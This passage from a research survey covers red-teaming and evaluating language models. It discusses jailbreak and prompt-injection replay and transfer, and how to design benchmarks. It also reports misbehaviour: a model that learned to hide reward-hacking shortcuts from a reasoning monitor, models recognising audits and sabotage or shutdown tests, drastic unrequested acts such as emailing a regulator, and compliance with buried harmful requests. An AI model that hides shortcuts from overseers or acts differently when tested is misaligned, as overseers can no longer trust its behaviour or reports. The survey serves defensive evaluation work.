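Lim and Neo's tasks were also fairly ordinary, and sabotage scenarios are harder to disguise. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in their improved version of Petri, the best model could distinguish the results from real sessions only 62% of the time. All the models they checked still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes were so high. Kissane and colleagues had the same difficulty with a scenario in which the target faced shutdown. Using real material alone left the win rate near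 zero, rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. A script with the same plot would probably arouse the same suspicion. But if a model would be just as suspicious of such a situation in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be representative.

### What happened when audits became more realistic

If recognition were hiding a lot of misbehaviour, more realistic audits should find more of it, and several groups have tested this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible messages and rewrote the scenarios, which together cut stated recognition by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message, revise them using criticism from a copy of the target, and send the most realistic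 one. *ANCHOR* (2026) gave its auditor tools for creating a believable workplace around a command-line agent.

| Source | Change to the audit | Effect on measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | Filter and rewritten scenarios | Broadly similar, with fewer unrequested actions by several models |
| Kissane and colleagues | Real prompts, tools and code | No significant change in cheating on coding tasks |
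| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Several revised drafts of each message | Higher for three models, lower for GPT-5.5 |
| *ANCHOR* | Realistic workplace files and settings | Harm score rose from 82.1 to 85.9 |
| Lindner and colleagues | More realistic settings and fewer nudges | Sabotage fell close to zero |

The results are mixed, partly because making the audits more realistic also changed the scenarios. Anthropic found that some models missed opportunities for misbehaviour that had become less obvious. In the original audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour consisted of drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor had staged clear wrongdoing and left the model nobody else to contact. The realistic audits did not create that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic audits because it often went along with harmful requests buried in routine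 work, although it had refused the blunter versions.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a comparison with matched budgets. They gave two auditors about the same amount of compute across 50 scenarios. The first used it to make each message more realistic, while the second used it to make more attempts, with 235 turns spread over several branches instead of the usual 30 on one. The second auditor's most concerning branch showed worse behaviour than the first auditor's audits on all three targets, but was much less realistic on average. Even the second auditor's most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for the first auditor's audits.

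Choosing the worst of several branches favours the second auditor, because a branch can also rank worst through the judge's error. Both auditors adapted to the target, so the experiment compares realism with extra attempts and doesn't measure the value of feedback. Measuring that value would require a blind auditor with the same budget.

### Training against a monitor

Google found that a model had adapted to a monitor during training. The training run was meant to penalise *reward hacking*, which is taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa explain that the penalty accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

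Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

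A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts in its written reasoning could have been badly misled. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning it, and the total rose by 26% to 126. At the end, about 46 would be unmentioned and 80 mentioned. The monitor would have recorded a 10% fall while the true number rose by about a quarter. This calculation is approximate because the 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, not to a direct count.

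In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run, although two runs can differ by chance. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The experiment shows the effect of training a model against a monitor. The rise from 11.2% to 36.4% is not a static-to-adaptive gap, because the target changed during training and no evaluator was attacking it. Training would favour silent shortcuts simply because they avoid the penalty, so the model need not have intended to deceive anyone.

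## Can attacks found adaptively be frozen into a fixed test?

An evaluator can record a successful adaptive attack and replay it on any model. In published experiments, many recorded attacks failed when evaluators replayed them on the model they had originally succeeded against. On other models, their success rate ranged from zero to more than 90%.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) argue for recording attack prompts and reusing them as a fixed test. A live attack writes different prompts for each model, often with different amounts of computing power, and small changes to its settings can alter the result. A recorded set gives every model the same prompts, and the evaluator runs the compute-intensive search only once.

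Live attacks are also hard to repeat exactly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated search three times on an undefended model and compared which requests each run had broken. Agreement between runs averaged 0.62, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Inconsistent grading explains little of this variation, because the grader's verdicts on identical responses agreed at 0.93.

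### Replaying 62 successful attacks

Jain and colleagues replayed attacks from their experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 62 battles that the attacker had won (12 against Opus, 12 against GPT-5.4 and 38 against Gemini) and saved every input up to the winning one. They ran each sequence three times on each model, for a total of 558 trials. The target saw each input in a fresh session, so a mismatch with its earlier replies could not spoil the attack.

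The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials on the original target (67.2%, 95% CI 58% to 76%) and in 44 of 372 trials on the other two models (11.8%, 95% CI 7% to 17%).

| Attack found against | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Attacks found against GPT-5.4 and then tried on Gemini accounted for 26 of the 44 successful transfers. These attacks worked as well on Gemini as on GPT-5.4 itself, but attacks found against Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. Without the GPT-5.4-to-Gemini pairing, the transfer rate would be 5.4%.

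Attacks found against Opus mostly failed on Gemini, even though Gemini was the weakest of the three models overall. In the main experiment, Opus was prone to giving away the password, while Gemini was prone to accepting the bad paper. An attacker who reads one model's replies will tend to find that model's particular weakness, and the resulting attack may fail against a model that lacks it. However, the estimates for individual pairs of models are imprecise. For example, the interval for attacks found against GPT-5.4 and replayed on Gemini runs from 47% to 94%.

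### Why an attack can fail on the model it beat

A recorded attack has worked at least once, but it may have been lucky. Suppose an attacker tries 100 prompts, of which ten work 90% of the time and the other 90 work 10% of the time. On average, nine prompts of each kind succeed. If the evaluator records those 18 and runs them again, only about nine will succeed, a replay rate of 50%. In general, the expected rate is

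$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

where $p$ is a prompt's chance of success on one attempt and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the prompts tried. The rate is below 100% unless every prompt either always works or never does.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how often successful prompts worked again, using an attack that makes random changes to a request until one version succeeds. At an ordinary temperature, successful text prompts worked again only 30% of the time, images 25% and audio 15%. At temperature zero, most prompts either consistently worked or consistently failed.

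Jain and colleagues' higher rate of 67.2% is partly due to their procedure. Each trial sent an average of about seven inputs and counted as a success if any of them worked, including ones that had failed in the original battle. Their attacker also had at most 15 attempts, so a success was less likely to be a fluke than one found by searching through thousands of random variations.

Some recorded successes are false positives, because the judge's verdicts also vary by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a prompt as a jailbreak only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in every one of several separate calls. This removes random errors but keeps any that the judge makes consistently.

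### Scripts that worked on one model first

Feng and colleagues report much higher transfer rates for SEMA, their open-loop attacker. They measured how often scripts that had succeeded on one model, the source, also succeeded on another. The table compares these rates on AdvBench with the success rates for all requests, and gives the same figures for Crescendo.

| Source and target | SEMA, all requests | SEMA, if the source failed to resist | Crescendo, all requests | Crescendo, if the source failed to resist |
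|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 85.1% | 35.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3% | 92.6% | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3% | 91.1% | 48.5% | 77.0% |

Counting only attacks that have already worked on one model raises their success rate on another, because it removes the weaker scripts and the requests that models refuse most firmly. SEMA succeeded on 79.9% of requests against Qwen, and 92.6% of those successful scripts also worked on GPT-4.1-mini. The overall rate on GPT-4.1-mini was 83.3%, so the scripts that failed on Qwen must have worked there about 46% of the time.

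The increase is larger for Crescendo, which succeeded against Qwen on only 36.0% of requests. The transfer rate is unreliable when very few attacks succeed on the source model. For example, FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, has a transfer rate of 33.3% from Llama to GPT-4.1-mini, but only six attacks succeeded on Llama, and two of those also succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini.

The choice of targets also favoured SEMA. Feng and colleagues had trained the attacker against the same Llama model they tested it on, so the 85.1% does not measure transfer to an unfamiliar target. GPT-4.1-mini was the easiest of the three models for SEMA to beat.

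Jain and colleagues also replayed only successful attacks, so this selection can't explain why their transfer rate was so much lower. Their attacker adapted its inputs to one target's replies, while SEMA generates its scripts without using any target's replies. The targets in Jain and colleagues' study were also far more resistant, and the attacks had to cause a specific failure in a specific task.

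### Human conversations turned into single prompts

Human testers' conversations can still work as attacks after a more drastic change. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 successful jailbreak conversations from MHJ, the dataset of attacks by Li and colleagues' human testers. Their method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), puts all the tester's messages from a conversation into one prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code, and leaves out the model's replies.

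| Target | Original conversation | Range for the three formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–62.6%, and 63.1% for bullets | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, the single prompt has three chances to succeed and the conversation has one, so the column exaggerates the benefit of conversion. With one format, the change ranged from a loss of 7.8 percentage points to a gain of 14.3. The threshold for success was also fairly low. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of responses with the maximum harmfulness score was 31.7% for the conversations and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single prompts.

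Still, most of these attacks worked without the replies that the testers had used to find them. Tactics that depended on a reply, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal, tended to work less well in a single prompt. The dataset contains only successful attacks developed against specially defended models, so the results may not hold for typical attacks or for better-defended targets.

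### Attacks that worked across the 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their prompt injection competition on the 13 original models and two new ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

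One participant used an especially general template, with small changes of wording, in 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The count excludes failed attempts, so it shows how widely the template could work but not how reliably.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. This explanation does not account for Jain and colleagues' results, in which attacks on Opus 4.6 seldom transferred. Participants in the competition could reuse attacks across models, so some attacks recorded against Opus 4.5 may have started on weaker models. Jain and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, faced only one target per battle.

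### Models used to collect the attacks look worse

Suppose 20 of 100 possible attacks work on one model, 20 work on another, and 10 of these work on both. The models are equally vulnerable, but a test built from the 20 attacks that work on the first gives failure rates of 100% for the first and 50% for the second. Combining both sets gives 30 attacks and a failure rate of 67% for each model. A third model vulnerable to 20 of the 100 attacks would have the same rate only if all 20 were in the combined set.

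Jain and colleagues' replays show how large this bias can be.

| Target | All 62 sequences | Only sequences found against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 60.8% | 40.3% |

Including its own attacks makes Opus look four times as vulnerable. The second column is not a fair ranking either, because each model faces a different set of attacks. Gemini faces 24 sequences, half of them from GPT-5.4, while the other two models each face 50, mostly from Gemini.

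The same bias can make a model that participants never attacked look more robust than it is. In the competition reruns, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the new Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but the set included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older one, and none were chosen that way for the newer one. The bias does not always decide the result. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without written reasoning, which participants had not attacked, and 30% on the reasoning version, which they had.

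Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar problem in tests of language understanding. They removed the questions that one model found easy and tested 18 models on the rest. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. The filtering also left too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. A set of recorded jailbreaks can have a similar flaw, since a collector who keeps every apparent success also keeps the attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successful.

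Using several models to select the attacks can reduce the bias. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues generated a large pool of prompts, tested them on four small open models, and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool. When they rebuilt the set without using any Llama models, the success rate on a larger Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Another set, which shared no prompts with the original, ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, with about four of the 45 pairs reversed.

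This set had two weaknesses. Prompts that beat nearly every model are less useful for telling models apart, and the test could clearly separate only 71.1% of model pairs, down from 86.7% with random selection. The set also succeeded only 7.0% of the time on a Llama model protected by RR, a defence that Li and colleagues' human testers had beaten on 51.7% of requests. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is per prompt and the second is per request, with up to three testers. Still, anyone relying on the recorded set would have overestimated how well RR resists a determined person.

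### How published attacks lose force

Once an attack is public, a developer can add it to a filter or train a model to refuse it. The recorded version then stops working, even if a small change would make it work again. In CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new attack did far better than the best published one, which shows how misleading relying on old attacks can become.

Other results are consistent with such a decline. In the *Jailbreak Distillation* experiments, adding well-known "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts to harmful requests produced an average success rate of 27.4%, only nine points above the 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. Prompts freshly generated by four automated attacks averaged between 48.6% and 69.9%.

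*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of attacks using prewritten text transformations almost never worked on either model. Attacks that adapted or used persuasion produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. A newer model can be easier to break. The two kinds of attack tried on all three models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1) succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, in 8.2% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5.

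These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on published attacks, because the attacks differ in other ways besides how long they have been public. An evaluator could estimate that effect by publishing half of a newly collected set, keeping the other half private, and later running both on new models. If the published half's success rate fell more, publication would be the likely reason.

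A fixed set also becomes dated because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked the jailbreaks in circulation over ten months. A detector trained on the early ones at first missed 0.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging one in a thousand harmless prompts. Its miss rate later rose to 5.5%.

Keeping attacks private slows the first kind of ageing, but developers need to see attacks to fix the weaknesses behind them. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of their attacks, all of which had failed to transfer to closed models, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. If a developer trains on those attacks, a later fall in their success rate will be weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

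## How should a benchmark be built and its results reported?

An evaluator should start from the claim the benchmark has to support, because it determines most of the other choices: what the attacker sees and knows, the number of attempts allowed, the target's memory, the attackers, the judge, the stopping rule, and a check on ordinary tasks. Few of these choices have a single right answer, but many can change the result by tens of percentage points, so a report has to state them.

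### The claim

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, builds each assessment around an organisation's own testing objectives. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to advance scientific understanding. For a real risk, they consider demonstrating attacks valuable even if "harmful" has no precise definition. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions.

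| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| An update has not brought back known weaknesses | The same fixed set on both versions |
| One model resists a list of known attacks better than another | A fixed set collected without using either model |
| A persistent attacker rarely succeeds within 15 attempts | Several adaptive attackers with 15 attempts each |
| Reading the replies helps an attacker | An adaptive and a blind attacker with the same budget |
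| A defence works even if its design becomes public | An adaptive attacker who knows the design |

A fixed set is better suited to the first two claims. Developers can run one after every change to a model, as a *regression test*. If an attack that used to fail now succeeds repeatedly, the change has probably weakened the model. Because both versions receive the same inputs, differences in the attacker's luck or skill can't explain the result. A fixed set also requires less computation. With 200 goals, it needs 200 replies from the target, while an adaptive attacker with 15 attempts per goal may need 3,000, plus the computation to run the attacker.

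However, a successful attack from a fixed set proves that the target has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that this particular attack didn't work. Claims about determined attackers or the strength of a defence therefore need an adaptive test.

The claim should also specify the form of the target, such as a model alone or an agent with tools, because results for one may not predict results for the other. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) ran three multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with and without simulated tools. With tools, the success rate fell from 91% to 78% for Crescendo and from 76% to 55.5% for X-Teaming, but rose from 51% to 56% for ActorAttack.

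### What the attacker sees and knows

Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only its replies, so a test attacker with the same limits gives the most realistic estimate of the risk from outsiders. The test is stricter if the attacker knows how the defence works or can see the model's internal scores. The stricter test suits a claim that a defence is secure, because the defence's design may leak or attackers may work it out. Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, so for these models the stricter test is also the realistic one.

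An evaluator who has the resources to run both should do so and report the knowledge effect. The report should also list exactly what the attacker receives after each attempt, because an attacker who sees the judge's score has information that a real product would rarely reveal.

NIST's latest draft taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), provides terms for describing all this. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

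### The attempt budget

Allowing one attempt per goal takes little compute and suits claims about people who ask once and give up. Claims about persistent attackers call for more attempts, which take more compute and give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The right number depends on how easily a real attacker can try again. Someone with a free chatbot account may be able to try hundreds of times, but may get only a few attempts if the service suspends accounts.

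The single-attempt rate is sometimes more useful even when the attacker makes many attempts. If an attacker emails the same injection to 1,000 people and it hijacks 0.5% of their agents, about five people become victims. ASR@*k* is the relevant measure when an attacker keeps trying to hijack one person's agent.

Instead of a single number, evaluators can report the success rate after every attempt up to the limit, so readers can use the rate for the number of attempts that fits their situation. The report still has to define an attempt, because fifty messages could make up one long conversation or ten short ones, and the attacking model may do a lot of work between messages.

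### The target's memory

A target that has no memory of earlier attempts represents a service where the attacker can open a new chat or account every time. A target that remembers them represents one long conversation, or a service that monitors each user. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, giving the target a memory nearly halved one attacker's success rate.

*Stateful* defences can't work without memory, so a benchmark that resets the target after every message would make them look useless. Eric Wong described a benchmark for these defences in a 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*. The benchmark's attacks are spread over several steps, and tests of a single turn can almost never detect them.

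A middle option is to let the attacker delete failed attempts from the conversation, as many chat products do by letting users edit an earlier message. Dou and Yang built a version of X-Teaming that can delete attempts this way, and it succeeded on 76% of 200 HarmBench goals, compared with 65% for the original. The new version achieved 47 goals that the original did not, and it used at least one deletion on 36 of them. It also had a separate model directing the attack, so deletion may not account for the whole difference.

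### The attackers

Automated attackers are cheap, and other evaluators can rerun them. Skilled people find attacks that programs miss, but human testing is expensive and varies from tester to tester. A reasonable compromise is to run automated attackers on every model and have people test the most important claims.

Using one attacker makes targets easy to compare, but that attacker's weaknesses can make a target look safe. Using several attackers with different methods reduces that risk. The report should then give both the share of goals on which any attacker succeeded and each attacker's own result, because the combined figure partly reflects a larger total budget.

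### The judge

A program is the best judge when success can be checked exactly, as with a transfer of money. It is cheap and consistent, though it may miss unusual forms of success. Judging free text usually requires a language model or a person. People are slow and expensive, and Rando and colleagues note that even they can struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Whichever judge a benchmark uses, it should be separate from the defence. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could filter its output with the benchmark's own judge and get a perfect score without stopping any attack that the judge fails to recognise. The judge should also differ from any model that guides the attacker, since the attacker may learn to exploit that model's errors.

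Evaluators also need to know how often the judge is wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In an adversarial benchmark, the sample should include replies to both the fixed and the adaptive attacker, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

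### The stopping rule

Stopping an attack at the first success saves money and is enough to calculate ASR@*k*. But the attack ends too early if the judge wrongly marks an attempt as successful, and the results don't show whether a successful input would work again. Making all *k* attempts on every goal costs more but gives a success rate per attempt. A cheaper alternative is to stop at the first success and repeat the successful input a few times.

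Evaluators should also decide beforehand when the whole experiment will end. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally safe models after each of five equal batches of goals, and stops as soon as a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator then has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Statisticians have methods that correct for such repeated checks. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced optstop, an open-source tool to help evaluators decide when to stop and where to spend their computing budget.

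### The cost of false refusals

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and is useless. A benchmark therefore needs a set of ordinary tasks, with the same safeguards switched on. *Gandalf the Red*, the study of the password game, measures attackers and ordinary users separately. The *attacker failure rate* is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many messages they send in a session. The *session completion rate* is the share of users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A developer can combine the two in a single score:

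$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda R.$$

Here $Q$ is security, $R$ is usefulness, and $\lambda$ is the weight on usefulness, which the developer sets between 0 and 1. Suppose that defence A stops 90% of attackers and completes 99% of users' sessions, while defence B stops 97% and completes 85%. B scores higher than A only if $\lambda$ is below one third. A bank might reasonably choose B, and the developer of a homework helper might reasonably choose A, so a report should give both rates as well as the combined score.

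Counting whole sessions shows how small error rates add up. A defence that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages at random interrupts 18% of 20-message conversations.

The attack data came from 15,448 players, who sent 279,675 prompts over about five weeks in 2024. For ordinary use, the researchers had 1,000 everyday prompts and 60 borderline ones, legitimate requests written to set off the defences. Most defences interrupted users far more often on the borderline prompts. The measured rate of interruptions therefore depends heavily on whose messages the evaluator uses, and the best source is the product's own users.

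A defence can make a chatbot less useful without making it refuse requests. When the researchers put a defence into the chatbot's standing instructions, its answers became shorter and their content changed, even when it refused nothing. Checking only for blocked messages would have missed these changes.

The results also show why developers combine defences. When the researchers sent the last prompts from players' sessions to three different defences, all three blocked the same prompt only 14.5% of the time, so a system that blocks a message whenever any of the three would is much harder to beat. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached a level with such a system got past it, depending on the type of application. However, the system also blocks every harmless message that any of the three would block.

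Another option is to end a session after a set number of blocked messages. The researchers estimated that a limit of three, added to the combined defence, would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the separate defences caught. They based this estimate on recorded sessions whose players had not faced the limit. Players who knew about it might have been more careful or started new sessions, so the 75% is closer to a replay result than to a test against an adaptive attacker. The study also covers only a password game, and the researchers put more work into some defences than others, so it doesn't show which type of defence is best in general.

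### Can results from different attackers be compared?

Results from adaptive benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker. If one laboratory reports an attack success rate of 30% and another reports 15% for a different model, the second model may be safer or the second laboratory's attacker may be worse. A fixed set avoids this problem because every model gets the same messages.

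Evaluators can reduce the problem by *pinning* the attacker, which means using the same model version, instructions and settings against every target. An open-weight model is a good choice because the evaluator can keep a copy. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update hosted models without announcing it, so a hosted attacker could change between two tests. The target could change too, so the report should give its version and the date of the test. A pinned attacker gradually becomes outdated. When evaluators replace it, they can run the old and new attackers on some of the same targets to see how much of any change in results comes from the attacker.

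Testing against several pinned attackers shows whether a ranking depends on one of them. If model A does better than model B against four attackers out of five, the ranking is more believable than one based on a single attacker, especially if that attacker was trained against a relative of model B.

Published transcripts let other people check whether the reported successes were real, rescore the attacks with another judge, and see whether the attacker strayed from its goal. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, but evaluators can share them with vetted researchers. Transcripts can't replace a live test of a new model, because recorded attacks are often less effective when replayed.

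Comparing an adaptive attacker with a blind one on the same budget shows how much the adaptive attacker gained from reading the replies. The blind control also helps other laboratories interpret the result. If two laboratories run the same blind attacker on the same target and get similar success rates, a difference between their adaptive results probably comes from the adaptive attackers rather than the judge or the settings.

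Giving every model identical messages is also less fair than it seems. The International Network recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but says that whether to standardise prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. The same applies to attacks, so the results of a fixed set also depend on the attacker who wrote it.

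These measures allow fair comparisons within one benchmark, but they don't make an ASR of 30% from one benchmark comparable with an ASR of 15% from another that uses different goals, attackers and judges. The conditions of coherence and validity set out earlier still apply.

### An invented report on 200 goals

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot on 200 harmful goals. The fixed set contains one message per goal. For each goal, a blind attacker sends that message and then 14 different ones prepared in advance. An adaptive attacker starts with the same message but writes the other 14 in response to the chatbot's replies. Both attackers use the same model to write their messages, and neither has any information about the defence. The same judge scores both, and the chatbot has no memory of earlier attempts.

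| Test | Goals on which it succeeded | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, 1 attempt | 4 of 200 | 2% | 1% to 5% |
| Blind, up to 15 attempts | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Adaptive, up to 15 attempts | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

The gap between the static and adaptive attackers is 28 percentage points. More attempts account for 10 of those points (12 minus 2), and feedback accounts for the other 18 (30 minus 12). The effect of knowing how the defence works is unknown because neither attacker had that knowledge.

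The blind control was necessary because, without it, a reader might have used the formula for independent attempts, which turns a 2% chance per attempt into 26% after 15 attempts. The reader would then have attributed only four percentage points to feedback. The blind attacker actually reached only 12%, because some goals were much harder than others.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

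Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of goals, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.30$ and $n = 200$, the interval is 24% to 37%. The simpler textbook formula is unreliable when the measured rate is near zero. If an attacker failed on all 200 goals, that formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 1.9%.

The feedback effect should be reported with its own confidence interval. Because both attackers had the same goals, the evaluator can count the goals on which only one of them succeeded. Suppose the adaptive attacker alone succeeded on 42 and the blind attacker alone on 6. The 95% interval for the 18-point difference is then about 12 to 24 points. Treating the two tests as separate samples would widen it to 10 to 26 points. Dou and Yang published such counts for X-Teaming. The new version alone succeeded on 47 goals and the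 original alone on 25. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

A report should also print the whole curve, which in this example runs through the following points.

| Attempts per goal | Blind ASR | Adaptive ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 5 | 7% | 16% | 9 points |
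| 10 | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 15 | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

The adaptive curve is still rising at 15 attempts, so 30% is not the maximum. A reader whose service locks accounts after three attempts can use the 10% figure for three attempts.

The intervals don't cover errors by the judge, which add up over 15 attempts. Here, people could read all 84 successful transcripts in a few days. If they rejected six of the adaptive successes and three of the blind ones, the rates would fall to 27% and 10.5% and the feedback effect to 16.5 points. They would also have to read a sample of the failures to find successes the judge missed.

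The intervals also do not show how much the result would vary if the attacker ran again. The evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the whole test. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models that can help analyse this kind of data. NIST tested the statistical models on results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks and found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

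### Cost-to-break as a measure

*Cost-to-break is* the money, time or number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed. It is useful because persistent attackers eventually succeed against almost every model, so success rates without a time limit are hard to tell apart. The previous edition of NIST's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) notes that defences against attacks on AI mostly lack theoretical guarantees. Testing can still help developers block many routes of attack, so that an attack takes more effort or skill than would-be attackers can manage.

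Testers already describe models by the time or money needed to break them, as with the UK institute's hours per jailbreak and FAR.AI's estimates in dollars. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants in the company's first competition, in 2024, eventually broke every model, but the time required differed clearly between models. Some open models from Chinese laboratories took only minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

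In the invented report, the adaptive attacker would make about 2,500 attempts, because it stops working on a goal once it succeeds. At $0.40 each, these would cost about $1,000, or about $17 per successful goal. The blind attacker would make about 2,800 attempts at $0.10 each and spend about $12 per successful goal. It spends less per success than the adaptive one but succeeds on far fewer goals, so a low average cost doesn't mean that an attacker can achieve every goal at that price.

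The average also leaves out the goals on which the attacker failed. The adaptive attacker succeeded on only 30% of goals, so the evaluator knows only that the typical goal takes more than 15 attempts. Averaging over successes alone would make a very strong target look weak if the few successful attacks came quickly. The report should therefore give the cost and the share of goals broken at that cost. Because prices fall over time, the report should also give the number of attempts and hours as well as the dollars.

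### Private items and renewal

The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that developers train on them, deliberately or not. NIST took the same approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST grades models with exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests are for models that process both images and text.

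Outsiders can't check private test items for mistakes, so an evaluator may want to publish a few examples. Private items also don't stay private forever, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that runs it.

A benchmark therefore needs new attacks, and competitions are one source. Kahn reports that Gray Swan relaunched its public Arena in October 2026 with new scenarios every week until early November and $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

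Wong warns in the abstract of his talk that safer and more capable models need higher-stakes tests and datasets, which could keep most academics from doing this research.

Members of the public can also report attacks as they find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a proposal by AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for programmes to collect these reports. The two bodies warned that sorting and handling the reports could take a lot of work.

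Smaller updates to a benchmark take less work. CAISI staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent hijacking. They fixed bugs and added tasks in which the attacker runs a malicious program, steals a user's data in bulk or sends personalised phishing emails. They published the changes so that others could use them.

After a renewal, an evaluator should run at least one model on both the old and new sets, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a worse model. Suppose an old model failed on 10% of the old set and a new model fails on 12% of the new set. If the old model fails on 20% of the new set, the set has become harder and the new model is better.

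### What official guidance asks for

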